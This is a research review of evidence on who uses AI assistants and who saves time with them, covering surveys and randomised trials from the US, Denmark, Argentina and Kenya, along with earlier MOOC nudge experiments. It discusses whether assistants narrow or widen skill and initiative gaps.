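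The values exercise raised completion among learners from less developed countries from 17% to 41%, higher than the rate for learners from developed countries. The belonging exercise also roughly closed the gap between the two groups. In one of the courses, however, the values exercise slightly lowered completion among learners from developed countries. The sample from less developed countries was also small, making up only 16% of learners in the Stanford course, or about 370 people divided among three groups.

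The same team, with others, then ran a much larger test, reported in *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education* (Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues, 2020). Over two and a half years, they tried the values exercise again, along with several planning exercises, in 247 courses with 269,169 students from almost every country. One planning exercise asked students when and how they would fit in the coursework, and another asked them to choose someone to hold them to account. Results from smaller trials had been encouraging. In one of them, a planning exercise had raised completion by as much as 29% among committed students fluent in English.

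None of the five exercises significantly improved completion overall. Planning exercises increased activity for the first week or two, but the effect faded. The values exercise helped learners in less developed countries, but only in courses where they were already finishing at much lower rates than others. The gain there was almost 3 percent, according to Harvard Gazette's *Another disappointment for MOOCs* (2020), far below the jump from 17% to 41%. In some courses without such a gap, exercises had the opposite effect. Justin Reich, one of the researchers, told Young (2020), in *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result*, that the team had expected to finish successfully in six to nine months.

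The larger trial deserves much more weight because it covered far more people and courses, and the researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis methods in advance, so they could not pick out favourable results afterwards. They also tried using machine learning to choose an exercise for each student, but this worked no better than choosing at random or giving no exercise.

A single prompt at the start seems to help people begin but does little to keep them going for weeks. More frequent and personal contact might do better. *Digital Choice Architecture in Medical Education* describes a 2023 study in which personalised reminders raised students' clicks on course resources from 415 to 778 in planning courses, although clicking on resources is far from finishing a course.

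Everyone in the Kizilcec trials had already enrolled, so the exercises could not reduce the larger gap in who signs up. Somebody would have to approach people who had not thought of taking a course. Shafer (2015) suggests in *The Great Education Equalizer?* that teachers and school counsellors could do this by pointing students towards suitable courses. Some MOOCs already let teachers of Advanced Placement classes (college-level courses in American high schools) adapt the material for their pupils, who then get it whether or not they would have looked for it themselves.

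## Who uses AI assistants, and who saves time with them

No single log covers everyone who uses AI assistants, because people use several of them, at home and at work, through their own accounts or their employer's. Most evidence on who starts using them therefore comes from surveys, and the answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded.

### How many people use AI

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a quarterly survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. In May 2026, 62% said they used generative AI (programs that produce text, images, audio or video on request), and 45% of workers said they used it for their jobs. In August 2024, the figures were 45% and 33%, according to Equitable Growth's 2026 summary of the same name.

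Other surveys give different figures for work. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks, but its definition of AI included voice recognition and machine learning. Of those users, 30% had not used it in the past week, so about 39% of all workers had. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports lower figures from a Gallup study published in October: 28% of employees use AI at least weekly, and 54% have never used it at work. So about half of American workers have used AI on the job, and between a quarter and two-fifths use it in a typical week.

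### Education and income

The same surveys show large gaps by education and income. The U.S. Census Bureau (2026) surveyed about 30,000 households in June 2025. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) reports that 77% of adults in households earning $150,000 or more said they had used AI in the previous two months, against 42% in households earning under $25,000. The figures were 75% for people with a bachelor's degree and 33% for those without a high school diploma. The income gap is probably somewhat exaggerated because, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*, the question covered use by the household. A family of four has more chances to say yes than someone living alone, and usually has more income.

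At work, the education gap is much wider in whether people use AI than in how recently users have used it. In the March 2026 Census data, 46% of workers with at least a bachelor's degree used AI to interpret, translate or summarise information, compared with 16% of those with a high school diploma or less. Among people who used AI at work, 75% of the more educated group and 59% of the less educated group had used it in the past week.

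The largest recent survey allows a better calculation. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults, including 20,275 workers, for Northeastern University in the summer of 2026. They asked how often people used AI for work and how many hours a week it saved them. The last column of the table divides the third column by the second.

| Education | Use AI for work at least monthly | Use it and save an hour or more a week | Share of users who save an hour or more |
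|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate degree | 74% | 59% | about 80% |
| High school | 30% | 20% | about 67% |

If high school graduates used AI at the same rate as people with graduate degrees, and the new users were as likely to save time as existing ones, about 49% of high school graduates would save at least an hour a week. The gap between the two groups would shrink from 39 percentage points to about 10. This estimate is generous, since many non-users probably have jobs in which AI is of little use. Even so, most of the gap in who saves time comes from differences in who uses AI at all, much as the gap in MOOCs arose at enrolment.

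Lazer and colleagues found that 9% of workers say AI saves them eight or more hours a week, and that this group accounts for more than half of all the hours saved. The savings are concentrated partly because the 55% of workers who do not use AI regularly count as saving nothing. Exaggeration may also contribute, since a few enthusiasts who overestimate their savings would make the distribution look more unequal than it is. The respondents came from an online panel that was not a random sample, although the researchers weighted the answers to match the population.

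Time savings also rose with seniority. The survey sorted workers by job level, from people with limited experience who usually follow instructions to people who set strategy for their organisation. This scale roughly measures who sets their own goals at work, but it describes the job at least as much as the person. For example, a cleaner with plenty of initiative may still have no use for a chatbot at work.

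### People who do the same work

Bick and colleagues collected data that allow comparisons between people who do similar work. In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, they asked nearly 14,000 workers for their occupation, showed them the ten most important tasks listed for it in a US government-sponsored database, and asked which of those tasks they did and which ones AI regularly helped with.

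They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks have a majority of workers using AI for them, and no task exceeds 70%. The task with the highest rate is reading documents to gather technical information, where about six in ten of the people who do it use AI.

Bick and colleagues found that the task a worker was doing explained about 11% of the variation in whether they used AI for it. Adding the worker's education, race, sex and age raised this only to about 13%. When they instead gave each person an individual baseline, to allow for some people being more inclined than others to use AI for everything, the figure rose to 44%.

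This is the strongest survey evidence that the person matters. The personal part may well include initiative, but it also includes everything else that stays the same across one worker's tasks, such as the employer's rules, the occupation, a paid subscription and a helpful colleague. Bick and colleagues suggest experience, skills, beliefs, willingness to experiment and the work environment as possible explanations, but they had no data on most of these.

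Bick and colleagues said slightly more about autonomy. They predicted adoption in each occupation from one set of other researchers' ratings of how much AI could speed up each job. The table shows some of the occupations where adoption was furthest from the prediction.

| Occupation | Predicted share using AI | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
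| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Computer and office machine repairers | 36% | 76% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 21% | 49% |

Adoption was lower than expected mostly in clerical jobs, which have standard procedures and confidential records. It was higher than expected in jobs that, according to Bick and colleagues, tend to give workers a lot of freedom in how they work. This fits Frese and Fay's finding that having more control at work leads people to take more initiative. But autonomy is Bick and colleagues' interpretation, not something they measured, and this explanation fits chief executives better than laundry workers. They also report rates for occupations with as few as 20 respondents, so chance may explain some of the more surprising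 rates.

In organisations that provide AI tools, 67% of leaders use AI at least a few times a week, compared with 46% of employees who manage nobody, according to *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* (Axios, 2026). Gallup attributes this difference to leaders and managers mostly doing desk work that suits the tools. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that Gallup also found AI users more likely to hold good jobs already, so part of their advantage must predate AI.

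### Danish workers in the same jobs

Denmark has better data, because its national statistics office can send a survey to every Dane's digital mailbox and researchers can link the answers to official records of earnings, hours and occupation. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) uses a survey, conducted between November 2023 and January 2024, of about 18,000 workers in 11 occupations, such as accountants, teachers and software developers. Nearly all had heard of ChatGPT, and 41% had used it for work.

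Within the same occupation, women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work. Among colleagues in the same workplace with the same mix of tasks, the difference was still 12 points after allowing for age, experience and earnings. Younger and less experienced workers used it more. People who had earned more before ChatGPT existed also used it more, but only slightly. It would take an estimated 122% increase in earnings to raise use by 10 points.

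These comparisons remove most of the effect of job type. Humlum and Vestergaard also found more direct evidence of hesitation. Workers estimated that ChatGPT could halve the time they needed for about a third of their tasks. Yet among those who believed this about a particular task, only about 23% planned to use ChatGPT for it in the next two weeks. Among those who believed it but had never used ChatGPT, the figure was 3.3%.

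When asked why, 42% of workers in this position said they needed training, and 36% said their employer restricted use. Fewer than 9% feared losing their job or becoming dependent on the technology. Employer restrictions have nothing to do with initiative, because a financial advisor whose bank forbids ChatGPT is following the bank's rules. The need for training is harder to interpret. Using ChatGPT takes no technical training, and Humlum and Vestergaard suspect that some people who said they needed it were reluctant to try. Workers who had already tried ChatGPT were less likely to say they needed training.

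As part of the survey, the researchers also ran an experiment in which they showed a random group of workers expert estimates of how much time ChatGPT could save in their own job tasks. These workers revised their beliefs, and the change lasted at least two weeks, but they used ChatGPT no more than the others did. The experiment cannot show whether reluctance or employers' rules held them back, and it took place when ChatGPT was a year old.

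Employers seem to have more influence. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). Where the employer neither encouraged use nor provided tools or training, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot for work and 7% did so daily. Where the employer did all three, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily. On its face, this means many people who would not have started by themselves did start once their employer made it easy and expected.

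But employers did not adopt these policies at random. A firm whose work suits chatbots is more likely to buy them, and it may also attract people who would have used them anyway. Lazer and colleagues' figures on training have the same weakness. Among American AI users, 83% of those with formal training from their employer save at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of those without, but employers may train the people who already have the most use for AI. Bailey mentions Google research in which a single training session tripled daily AI use among British women. If that result holds up, it suggests that the Danish gender gap is not permanent.

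### Does experience widen the gap?

If people get better at using AI with practice, those who start first may pull further ahead. Anthropic (2026) tested this using one week of conversations from February 2026 with Claude, its own assistant, comparing people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The difference fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared conversations about the same narrow task, such as valuing a company. When it also accounted for country, Claude version and type of use, the difference was about 4 points.

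People who had used Claude longer also used it more for work and less for personal matters, and they were more likely to go back and forth with it than to hand over a job and accept the result. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war*, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, took the findings as a sign that people can learn to get more value from an assistant. Anthropic warns in its report that the differences in success "could deepen inequalities in the labor market".

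Anthropic also cautions that people who signed up early may have been more technical from the start, and that people who tried Claude a year ago and got nothing from it have left, so only the satisfied ones remain in the data. Another weakness is that Claude itself judged whether each conversation succeeded. A difference of 3 to 5 points per conversation is also small compared with the differences in uptake. Someone with a graduate degree is about two and a half times as likely as a high school graduate to use AI for work at all.

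Bick and colleagues found something similar across tasks. Among current users, those who were already using AI six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more tasks, out of an average of 4.7 tasks per worker. Early adopters are different people here too, so the researchers looked to the rest of each person's job for a reason to use AI that had little to do with the person's own enthusiasm.

Using AI for some tasks at work seems to make people more likely to use it for others. Suppose two office workers both write letters, but one also analyses data, for which most people use AI, and the other also arranges deliveries, for which nobody in the survey did. If the first is more likely to use AI for letters, the cause is probably something they picked up from the data analysis. Bick and colleagues estimated each worker's exposure to AI from how often other people used it for the same tasks. For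 every 10 percentage point rise in the share of a worker's other tasks done with AI, the chance of using it for the task in question rose by 5 to 7 points. Workers whose tasks led them to use AI on the job were also about 50 points more likely to use it at home, give or take roughly 25.

The method assumes that people who are keen on AI are no more likely than others to end up in jobs whose tasks suit it. Bick and colleagues controlled for broad occupation groups, but within narrowly defined occupations the tasks varied too little for a useful test. If the assumption is roughly right, the first use matters a great deal, because it makes every later use easier. A job can lead to that first use even if the worker shows little initiative. People without such a job, including those who are retired or unemployed, have to find their own reason to start.

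### Whether the saved hours are real

Almost all figures for time saved are self-reported. The Census Bureau asked people who had used AI at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it, which they could only estimate. A quarter said less than an hour and 31% said one to two hours, while 10% said AI saved no time and 3% said it added time. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they spend less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in mental effort.

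In the 2026 paper, Humlum and Vestergaard used Danish records to compare the earnings and recorded hours of chatbot users and non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared. Two years after its release, they found no difference, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for people who reported large productivity gains.

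Users may still have saved the time they reported. Of the Danish chatbot users, 85% said they spent the saved time on other work, and an employee who writes a report in half the time still works the same hours. Where almost everyone at a workplace uses AI, 66% of workers told Lazer and colleagues that their employer now expects more work from them, compared with 25% where only a few people use it. A gap in hours saved therefore need not become a gap in pay. Earnings did grow 12 percentage points faster for Danish users who moved to a new occupation than for other employed workers, but there were too few of these users to change the average, and people who change occupation may be unusually ambitious to begin with.

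### Agents that carry out long tasks

Most of these surveys asked about AI in general, and many respondents probably had a chatbot in mind. AI agents can carry out a long job in many steps after a single instruction. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, argue that agents will produce three kinds of gaps that earlier technology did not.

Availability is whether someone can get and use an agent, which depends on price, language, connection, digital skills and whether a company sells it in their country. Quality covers how capable and reliable the agent is, how fast it works, and what systems it can reach. An agent that can log in to a bank and make a payment is more useful than one that can only explain how. Quantity is the number of agents a person can run at once. Sharp and colleagues compare running many agents to directing a workforce, whereas earlier tools only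 made one person faster. They add that the gains shrink when the agents are too alike, because their work overlaps.

Agents can also compete directly. If a landlord's agent negotiates with a tenant's agent, the side with the better agent may get the better rent, however well the tenant bargains. Assistants on the market already differ in quality. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reports that OpenAI has more than 50 million paying subscribers among over 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly one in eighteen, and that it first released its Sol model only to trusted partners and selected organisations.

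Sharp and colleagues also set out the opposite case, that agents could remove obstacles that weigh most on poorer people. Claiming a benefit or appealing against a decision can take hours of form-filling, and wealthier people can pay someone to do it. A widely available agent could fill in the forms and look for benefits that a person is entitled to but has not claimed. Setting up an agent now takes some skill, but Sharp and colleagues expect this to matter less as people become able to delegate complicated tasks in ordinary language. Which effect is larger depends partly on who provides the agents. If public offices redesign their services around agents, citizens without one could be worse off than they are now.

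Sharp and colleagues offer a framework and some projections, but they did not measure who uses agents or how much users gain. They say equal access would not bring equal benefits, because people differ in the knowledge and strategy they bring. Differences in initiative would also make the benefits unequal. Agents mainly increase the gain from each use, rather than how many people use them or how often. If each use saved everyone ten times as much time, the gap in hours saved between people who use agents often and people who rarely start would also be ten times as large.

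A form-filling agent has the same limitation if it waits for instructions, but one that searches for unclaimed benefits unprompted would not. Bailey hopes agents could act as a team of experts for people who could never afford one. He has in mind would-be entrepreneurs who have "an idea and the drive" but no capital or staff, and he does not discuss people who have no idea yet.

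## Trials with a set task, where assistants mostly narrowed gaps

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the assistant, and researchers can compare the work itself instead of relying on people's estimates of time saved. The best-known early studies of AI at work mostly found that the people who had been doing worst gained most.

### Three early studies

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals online in January and February 2023. Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and learned that they could use it for the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that signing up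 took both groups the same effort. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

On the second task, people offered ChatGPT took 11 minutes less than the control group's average of 27, and their grades were 0.45 SD higher. They saved about 10 minutes whether their first grade had been low or high, but only those with a low first grade improved, by one or two points. Grades stayed the same for those who had started high. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 in the control group and 0.14 in the ChatGPT group, so a good first grade was a much weaker predictor of a good second grade among people offered ChatGPT.

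*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents, most in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat for a large company that sells business software. From autumn 2020 the company gave some of them a tool built on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. During a chat, the tool showed suggested replies and links to technical documents, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

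In a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, an AI assistant raised the number of customer problems that support agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. The researchers ranked agents by their speed, success rate and customer satisfaction before they got the tool. With it, the lowest fifth resolved about 0.5 more problems an hour, a gain of 36%. The top fifth did not become significantly more productive, and their success rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the tool passed on the best agents' habits, which the best agents already had. It may also have distracted them, or led them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

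This was mostly a staggered rollout, not a randomised trial. Managers chose who got the tool first, so the researchers compared changes in the results of agents who had it with changes among agents who did not. One worry is that agents who rank last in a given month have partly had bad luck and would recover anyway, while those at the top would slip back. But productivity rose among strong, average and weak agents alike after the tool arrived, which luck alone would not produce.

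Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. "Jagged" means that a model can do well on one task and badly on another that looks just as hard. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, report improvements of about 43% for the weaker half of the consultants and 17% for the stronger half. If these are percentages of each half's own starting score, the gap in points also narrowed unless the stronger half started more than two and a half times as high, which is unlikely.

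The consultants with AI were less likely than those without it to reach the right answer on a task beyond GPT-4's abilities. Whether AI helped therefore depended on the task the researchers set.

### The same task for people with more and less schooling

Employers had already selected the people in these studies for similar jobs, and Noy and Zhang's participants all had college degrees. A tool can narrow the differences among consultants without helping someone who left education at 18.

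Cruces and colleagues designed their trial to fill this gap. Between September and November 2025, they recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 through survey companies. People in the lower-education group had finished high school but had either not started a further degree or completed less than half of one. Those in the higher-education group had completed more than half. Each participant got an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to study a short report with a figure and a table, then reply with a diagnosis and a solution.

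A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1, in a chat window on the same page. Another AI model graded the replies using a detailed marking scheme. Two economics students marked a tenth of the replies by hand, without knowing who had used AI, and gave very similar scores.

Everyone then answered follow-up questions without AI. They had to explain the root cause of the problem to the boss, who in the scenario had not yet read their email, and answer two multiple-choice questions about the report. The table gives average scores in SD, with the lower-education group that had worked without AI set at zero.

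| | Lower education | Higher education | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Task, with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Follow-up, after working without AI | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Follow-up, after working with AI | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The assistant closed about three-quarters of the education gap on the task. The remaining gap of 0.14 SD is too small for a trial of this size to distinguish reliably from zero. People with less education who had the assistant did far better than people with more education who worked without it.

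Much less of this narrowing remained once the assistant was gone. The gap in the follow-up was a third smaller among people who had worked with AI, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The lower-education group scored significantly higher, by 0.17 SD, if they had used AI, and neither group did worse. That counts against the worry that people who rely on an assistant learn less than they would alone. But the follow-up came minutes later and concerned the same business problem, so it measures what people had taken in, not whether they could solve a new problem themselves.

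### Ceilings and copied answers

Scores can converge even if the weaker group hasn't caught up in any useful sense. If a test has a maximum score and the assistant gets everyone close to it, the stronger group has little room to show its advantage. Noy and Zhang's seven-point scale may have had this effect, because people who already scored 6 could work faster but could not score much higher. This is less of a concern in the customer support study, because the number of problems an agent can resolve in an hour has no fixed maximum.

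Cruces and colleagues checked for a ceiling effect by counting top marks. With AI, only about 13% of the lower-education group and 21% of the higher-education group scored between 9.75 and 10 out of 10, so most people still had room to improve. Results were closer to the ceiling on one part of the score, finding the root cause of the problem. Without AI, 49.5% of the lower-education group and 64.7% of the higher-education group found it. With AI, 84.1% and 88.1% did, and the gap fell from 15 percentage points to 4. Differences between percentages tend to shrink as both approach 100. The odds ratio, which is less sensitive to this, fell from about 1.9 to 1.4, so the gap did narrow, but by less than the percentages suggest.

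Copying is a more serious complication. About a third of Noy and Zhang's ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Another 53% said they had edited it, but they worked for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text. People who edited for longer did not get better grades. Graders also scored raw ChatGPT output as highly, on average, as the work of people who had used ChatGPT. The gap in grades therefore narrowed mostly because many people handed in the same program's writing.

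Among the Argentine participants who used the assistant, 64% pasted its text whole into their reply and another 34% used part of it. People with less education were 10 percentage points more likely to paste it whole. People with more education tended to give more detailed instructions and to combine the assistant's text with their own, which may be why they stayed slightly ahead. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, found that many users in other experiments also simply pasted in the AI's responses.

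An employer who wants a good reply to a customer may not care who wrote it, but copying matters more if the aim is for people to become more capable. Cruces and colleagues have some evidence on this. They grouped the people offered the assistant by how much of the task they asked it to help with and by whether they spent more or less time on the task than the median participant. Among people who asked for a lot of help, the slower and quicker groups scored about equally well on the task (1.88 and 1.97 SD). In the follow-up, the slower group scored 0.73 SD and the quicker group only 0.07 SD.

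The participants chose how long to spend, so the comparison cannot prove that the extra time caused the better follow-up scores. People who spend longer may be more conscientious. But time on task is a rough sign of persistence, which is part of initiative, and it was not tied to education in this trial. About 27% of the lower-education group asked for a lot of help and also took their time, compared with 28% of the higher-education group.

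The customer support agents seem to have learned something too. During outages of the tool, agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start still finished chats faster than they had before they ever used it, while those who had mostly ignored the suggestions showed no such improvement. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, it is hard to explain the result by copying, because the tool gave no suggestions during outages.

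### Gaps in skill and gaps in initiative

These results show that assistants can narrow gaps in skill, meaning differences in how well people do a job once they are doing it. They have also encouraged the view that AI is an equaliser. But participants were given their tasks, which left little room for gaps in initiative to appear.

In the Argentine trial, the boss's email set the goal. The assistant was already open on the page with the report loaded, and a short tutorial explained how to use it. The best answers earned 25,000 pesos in supermarket gift cards, worth more than 15 hours' pay at the minimum wage. Under these conditions, 81% of the lower-education group and 86% of the higher-education group used the assistant, and both groups averaged about three messages. The support agents had to do even less. Customers brought them the problems, the tool suggested replies unprompted, and good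 results earned bonuses.

Noy and Zhang acknowledged that a short prompt could describe any task in their trial, whereas many real tasks have vaguer objectives and require workers "to exercise initiative in determining what to do".

Taking part also required some initiative. Of the 1,795 eligible people who entered the Argentine trial, 35% did not finish and are missing from the results. People offered the assistant were no more likely to finish than the others (64% against 66%), though some may have left before they reached the task.

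The trial's figures can show how much the result depends on equal uptake. Some people in the control group appear to have used another AI tool against the rules, so the offer of the assistant raised AI use by only about 70 percentage points in each education group. Dividing the gains by that increase gives roughly 1.77 SD per additional user with less education and 1.17 SD per additional user with more. This assumes that the offer affected only people whose AI use it changed.

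On those figures, the gap narrows only if uptake among people with less education is more than two-thirds of uptake among people with more. In the trial it was 94%, but the difference in uptake can be much larger when workers decide for themselves. Lazer and colleagues found that 30% of American workers with a high school education used AI, compared with 74% of those with a graduate degree. At those rates, the average gains in the trial would have been about 0.53 SD and 0.87 SD, and the gap would have widened from 0.55 SD to about 0.88 SD. This is only an illustration, because the American groups are further apart in schooling than the trial's groups and do different jobs.

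Lichtinger makes a related criticism in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*. The experiments compare people doing the same work, so they show little about inequality between occupations, or between junior and senior staff, who usually do different work. They also mostly study AI that helps workers, so they show less about AI that replaces them. A support agent whose productivity rises by 36% would still lose the job if the company later replaced all its agents with AI.

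One result suggests that a set task can affect initiative afterwards. Two weeks after Noy and Zhang's experiment, 34% of the people who had been offered ChatGPT had used it in their real jobs in the past week, compared with 18% of the control group. After two months the figures were 42% and 27%. A single task of less than half an hour, with a reason to try the tool, seems to have led some people to start using it sooner than they otherwise would have. Reading expert estimates of the time they could save had no such effect on the Danish workers. Trying a tool may well persuade people better than hearing about it, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to settle this. ChatGPT was also only two months old when Noy and Zhang began, and 68% of the people they offered it to had never used it.

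### Newer models and mixed results

All four studies used models that OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger ones. The customer support tool ran on a model from 2020, and even the most recent trial, in Argentina, used GPT-4.1. Their results are therefore not estimates of what current assistants do. The consultants' failure on a task beyond GPT-4's abilities is probably the most dated finding, since newer models can do many things that GPT-4 could not.

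The effect of better models on the gap is less clear. If an assistant can complete the whole task from one instruction, everyone who gives that instruction should get much the same result, and differences in skill would matter less. But Cruces and colleagues caution that the relative gains of more and less educated people could shift as models improve. GPT-4.1 was good at organising information and writing fluently, which their less educated participants needed most help with. A model that improved mainly at advanced mathematics might help a mathematician more.

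Results for software developers are mixed. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers, in which an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% on average, and by more among less experienced developers. They also cite Daniotti and colleagues (2026), who found in data from more than 160,000 developers that the gains were concentrated among the experienced. The results might differ because Daniotti and colleagues observed developers who had chosen to use AI, whereas Cui and colleagues ran experiments on access to a tool, but the two studies also measured different kinds of work.

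*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers another explanation for why some trials narrowed gaps and others widened them. Where gaps narrowed, the AI either supplied expertise that weaker users lacked or worked on tasks it did reliably well. Where AI widened gaps or did harm, as in a trial with Kenyan business owners, users had to decide which of its answers to accept. But users also had to make that decision in some trials where gaps narrowed. The customer support agents could ignore the tool, and they followed only 38% of its suggestions on average. Noy and Zhang's writers could have rejected everything ChatGPT wrote. Having to judge the AI's output seems to do little harm when the output is mostly good, and the harm probably grows as mistakes become more common or harder to spot.

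*AI and jobs* concludes that a task's ambiguity affects the results more than its complexity does. Gains are most consistent on structured tasks, while results on ambiguous ones depend more on users' skill with AI and their strategy.

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), the task was only partly set. The researchers chose a technical subject, but the learners had to work out what to ask. People were randomly assigned to study on their own with either traditional resources or an AI assistant. AI improved performance on average. Skill at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who gained, while grade point average and prior knowledge did not. People with little of this skill gained little, and some did worse than they would have without AI.

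Anand and Idan also gave some participants conceptual maps, which lay out the ideas in a subject and how they connect. The maps reduced the spread of results. A map shows someone who does not know what to ask which topics to ask about, so it may replace some of the skill that the open-ended version required. The participants still had a subject to study and a researcher expecting them to study it.

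## Trials in which users chose what to ask and what to do with the answer

In 2023 researchers gave several hundred Kenyan business owners an AI adviser. The owners decided whether to ask it anything, what to ask about, and which suggestions to try on their customers.

### An AI adviser on WhatsApp

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (a 2024 working paper, since published in *Management Science*), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small business owners through Facebook adverts that did not mention AI. The businesses ranged from poultry farms and fast-food stalls to clothes shops and internet cafés. The owners were 26 years old on average, and 53% had finished college. The working paper reports that all but the top and bottom 5% made between about $15 and $340 a month in profit.

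The trial randomly gave 322 business owners access to an adviser on WhatsApp, an app that nearly 90% of Kenyans use. The adviser ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The other 318 owners got links to free business guides from the International Labour Organization. Earlier research had found that sending people such guides does not improve their business, so the guides served as a placebo. Both groups got regular reminders to use what they had received.

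The researchers gave the adviser standing instructions to find out about the business first, then offer three to five cheap, practical strategies and explain each one. An owner could type a number to get more detail on a suggestion. A short introduction warned owners that the advice could be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about what to follow. It also recommended giving details. For example, a farmer should describe the crop, the size of the plot and any trouble with drought instead of just asking how to make more money.

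Owners reported their sales and profits for the past week and month in three surveys before the launch and four after it. The researchers combined these figures into one index. Follow-up lasted about two and a half months, according to Columbia Business School, where David Holtz, one of the researchers, works. About 97% of owners completed every survey, and the rate was nearly the same in each group, so dropout can hardly explain the results.

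### Gains for strong businesses, losses for weak ones

On average, the adviser made no statistically significant difference. But the researchers had planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses had been above and below the median on the index, and the two groups fared very differently.

The table gives a p-value for each comparison. This is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the adviser had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The last column adjusts the p-values for the number of tests, because running many tests will produce a few low ones by luck.

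| Comparison | Effect on sales and profits | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | No significant effect | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Weaker businesses (below the median) | Nearly 10% worse | Below 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Stronger businesses (above the median) | Over 15% better | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Difference between the two groups | Over 0.20 SD | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The evidence is fairly firm for the loss among weaker businesses and for the difference between the groups, but not for the gain among stronger businesses. In the abstract of the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the researchers write only that owners of stronger businesses "may have benefited". A few successful businesses earn far more than the rest, which makes the average gain in that group hard to estimate precisely.

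The estimated difference between the groups has also shrunk as the researchers revised the paper. It was 0.27 SD in 2024, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.48. Results were weakest on a scale similar to a logarithm, where a rise from 100 to 200 shillings counts about as much as one from 10,000 to 20,000. The researchers prefer plain shillings because the logarithm-like scale is very sensitive to businesses that report earning nothing.

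"Nearly 10% worse" means worse than similar owners who got the guides. Average monthly profit across the whole trial rose from about 19,600 to 25,800 shillings, so some weaker businesses may have grown more slowly rather than shrunk. Still, if using the assistant harms weaker users on average, persuading more of them to use it widens the gap.

Practice with chatbots did not seem to help. In the surveys, 36% of owners said they already used ChatGPT at least once a week, and the adviser's effect was not significantly different for them. (*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, by the same researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that 80% had never used generative AI, which is hard to square with that figure.) The effect did not differ significantly between men and women either.

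### Similar questions, different decisions

The weaker owners asked the adviser more than the stronger owners did, which suggests that a lack of initiative did not hold the weaker owners back. About 90% of them asked at least one question, compared with 86% of the stronger owners. Among users, the weaker owners averaged 18.7 messages and the stronger owners 15.5. The two groups' questions were similar in length and topic, and the median user in each group received 15 suggestions.

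For the 2024 version, Otis and colleagues also trained a computer model to predict from an owner's questions whether the business was above or below the median. It was right 49.2% of the time, no better than chance. Because it was trained on fewer than 300 people, it could have missed subtle differences, but it would probably have detected a large one.

The researchers asked owners to describe recent changes to their businesses and searched the answers for certain words. Among weaker owners, 41% of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with it. The adviser did not significantly change this share among stronger owners, but those who had it used about 20% more unusual words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which suggests more specific changes.

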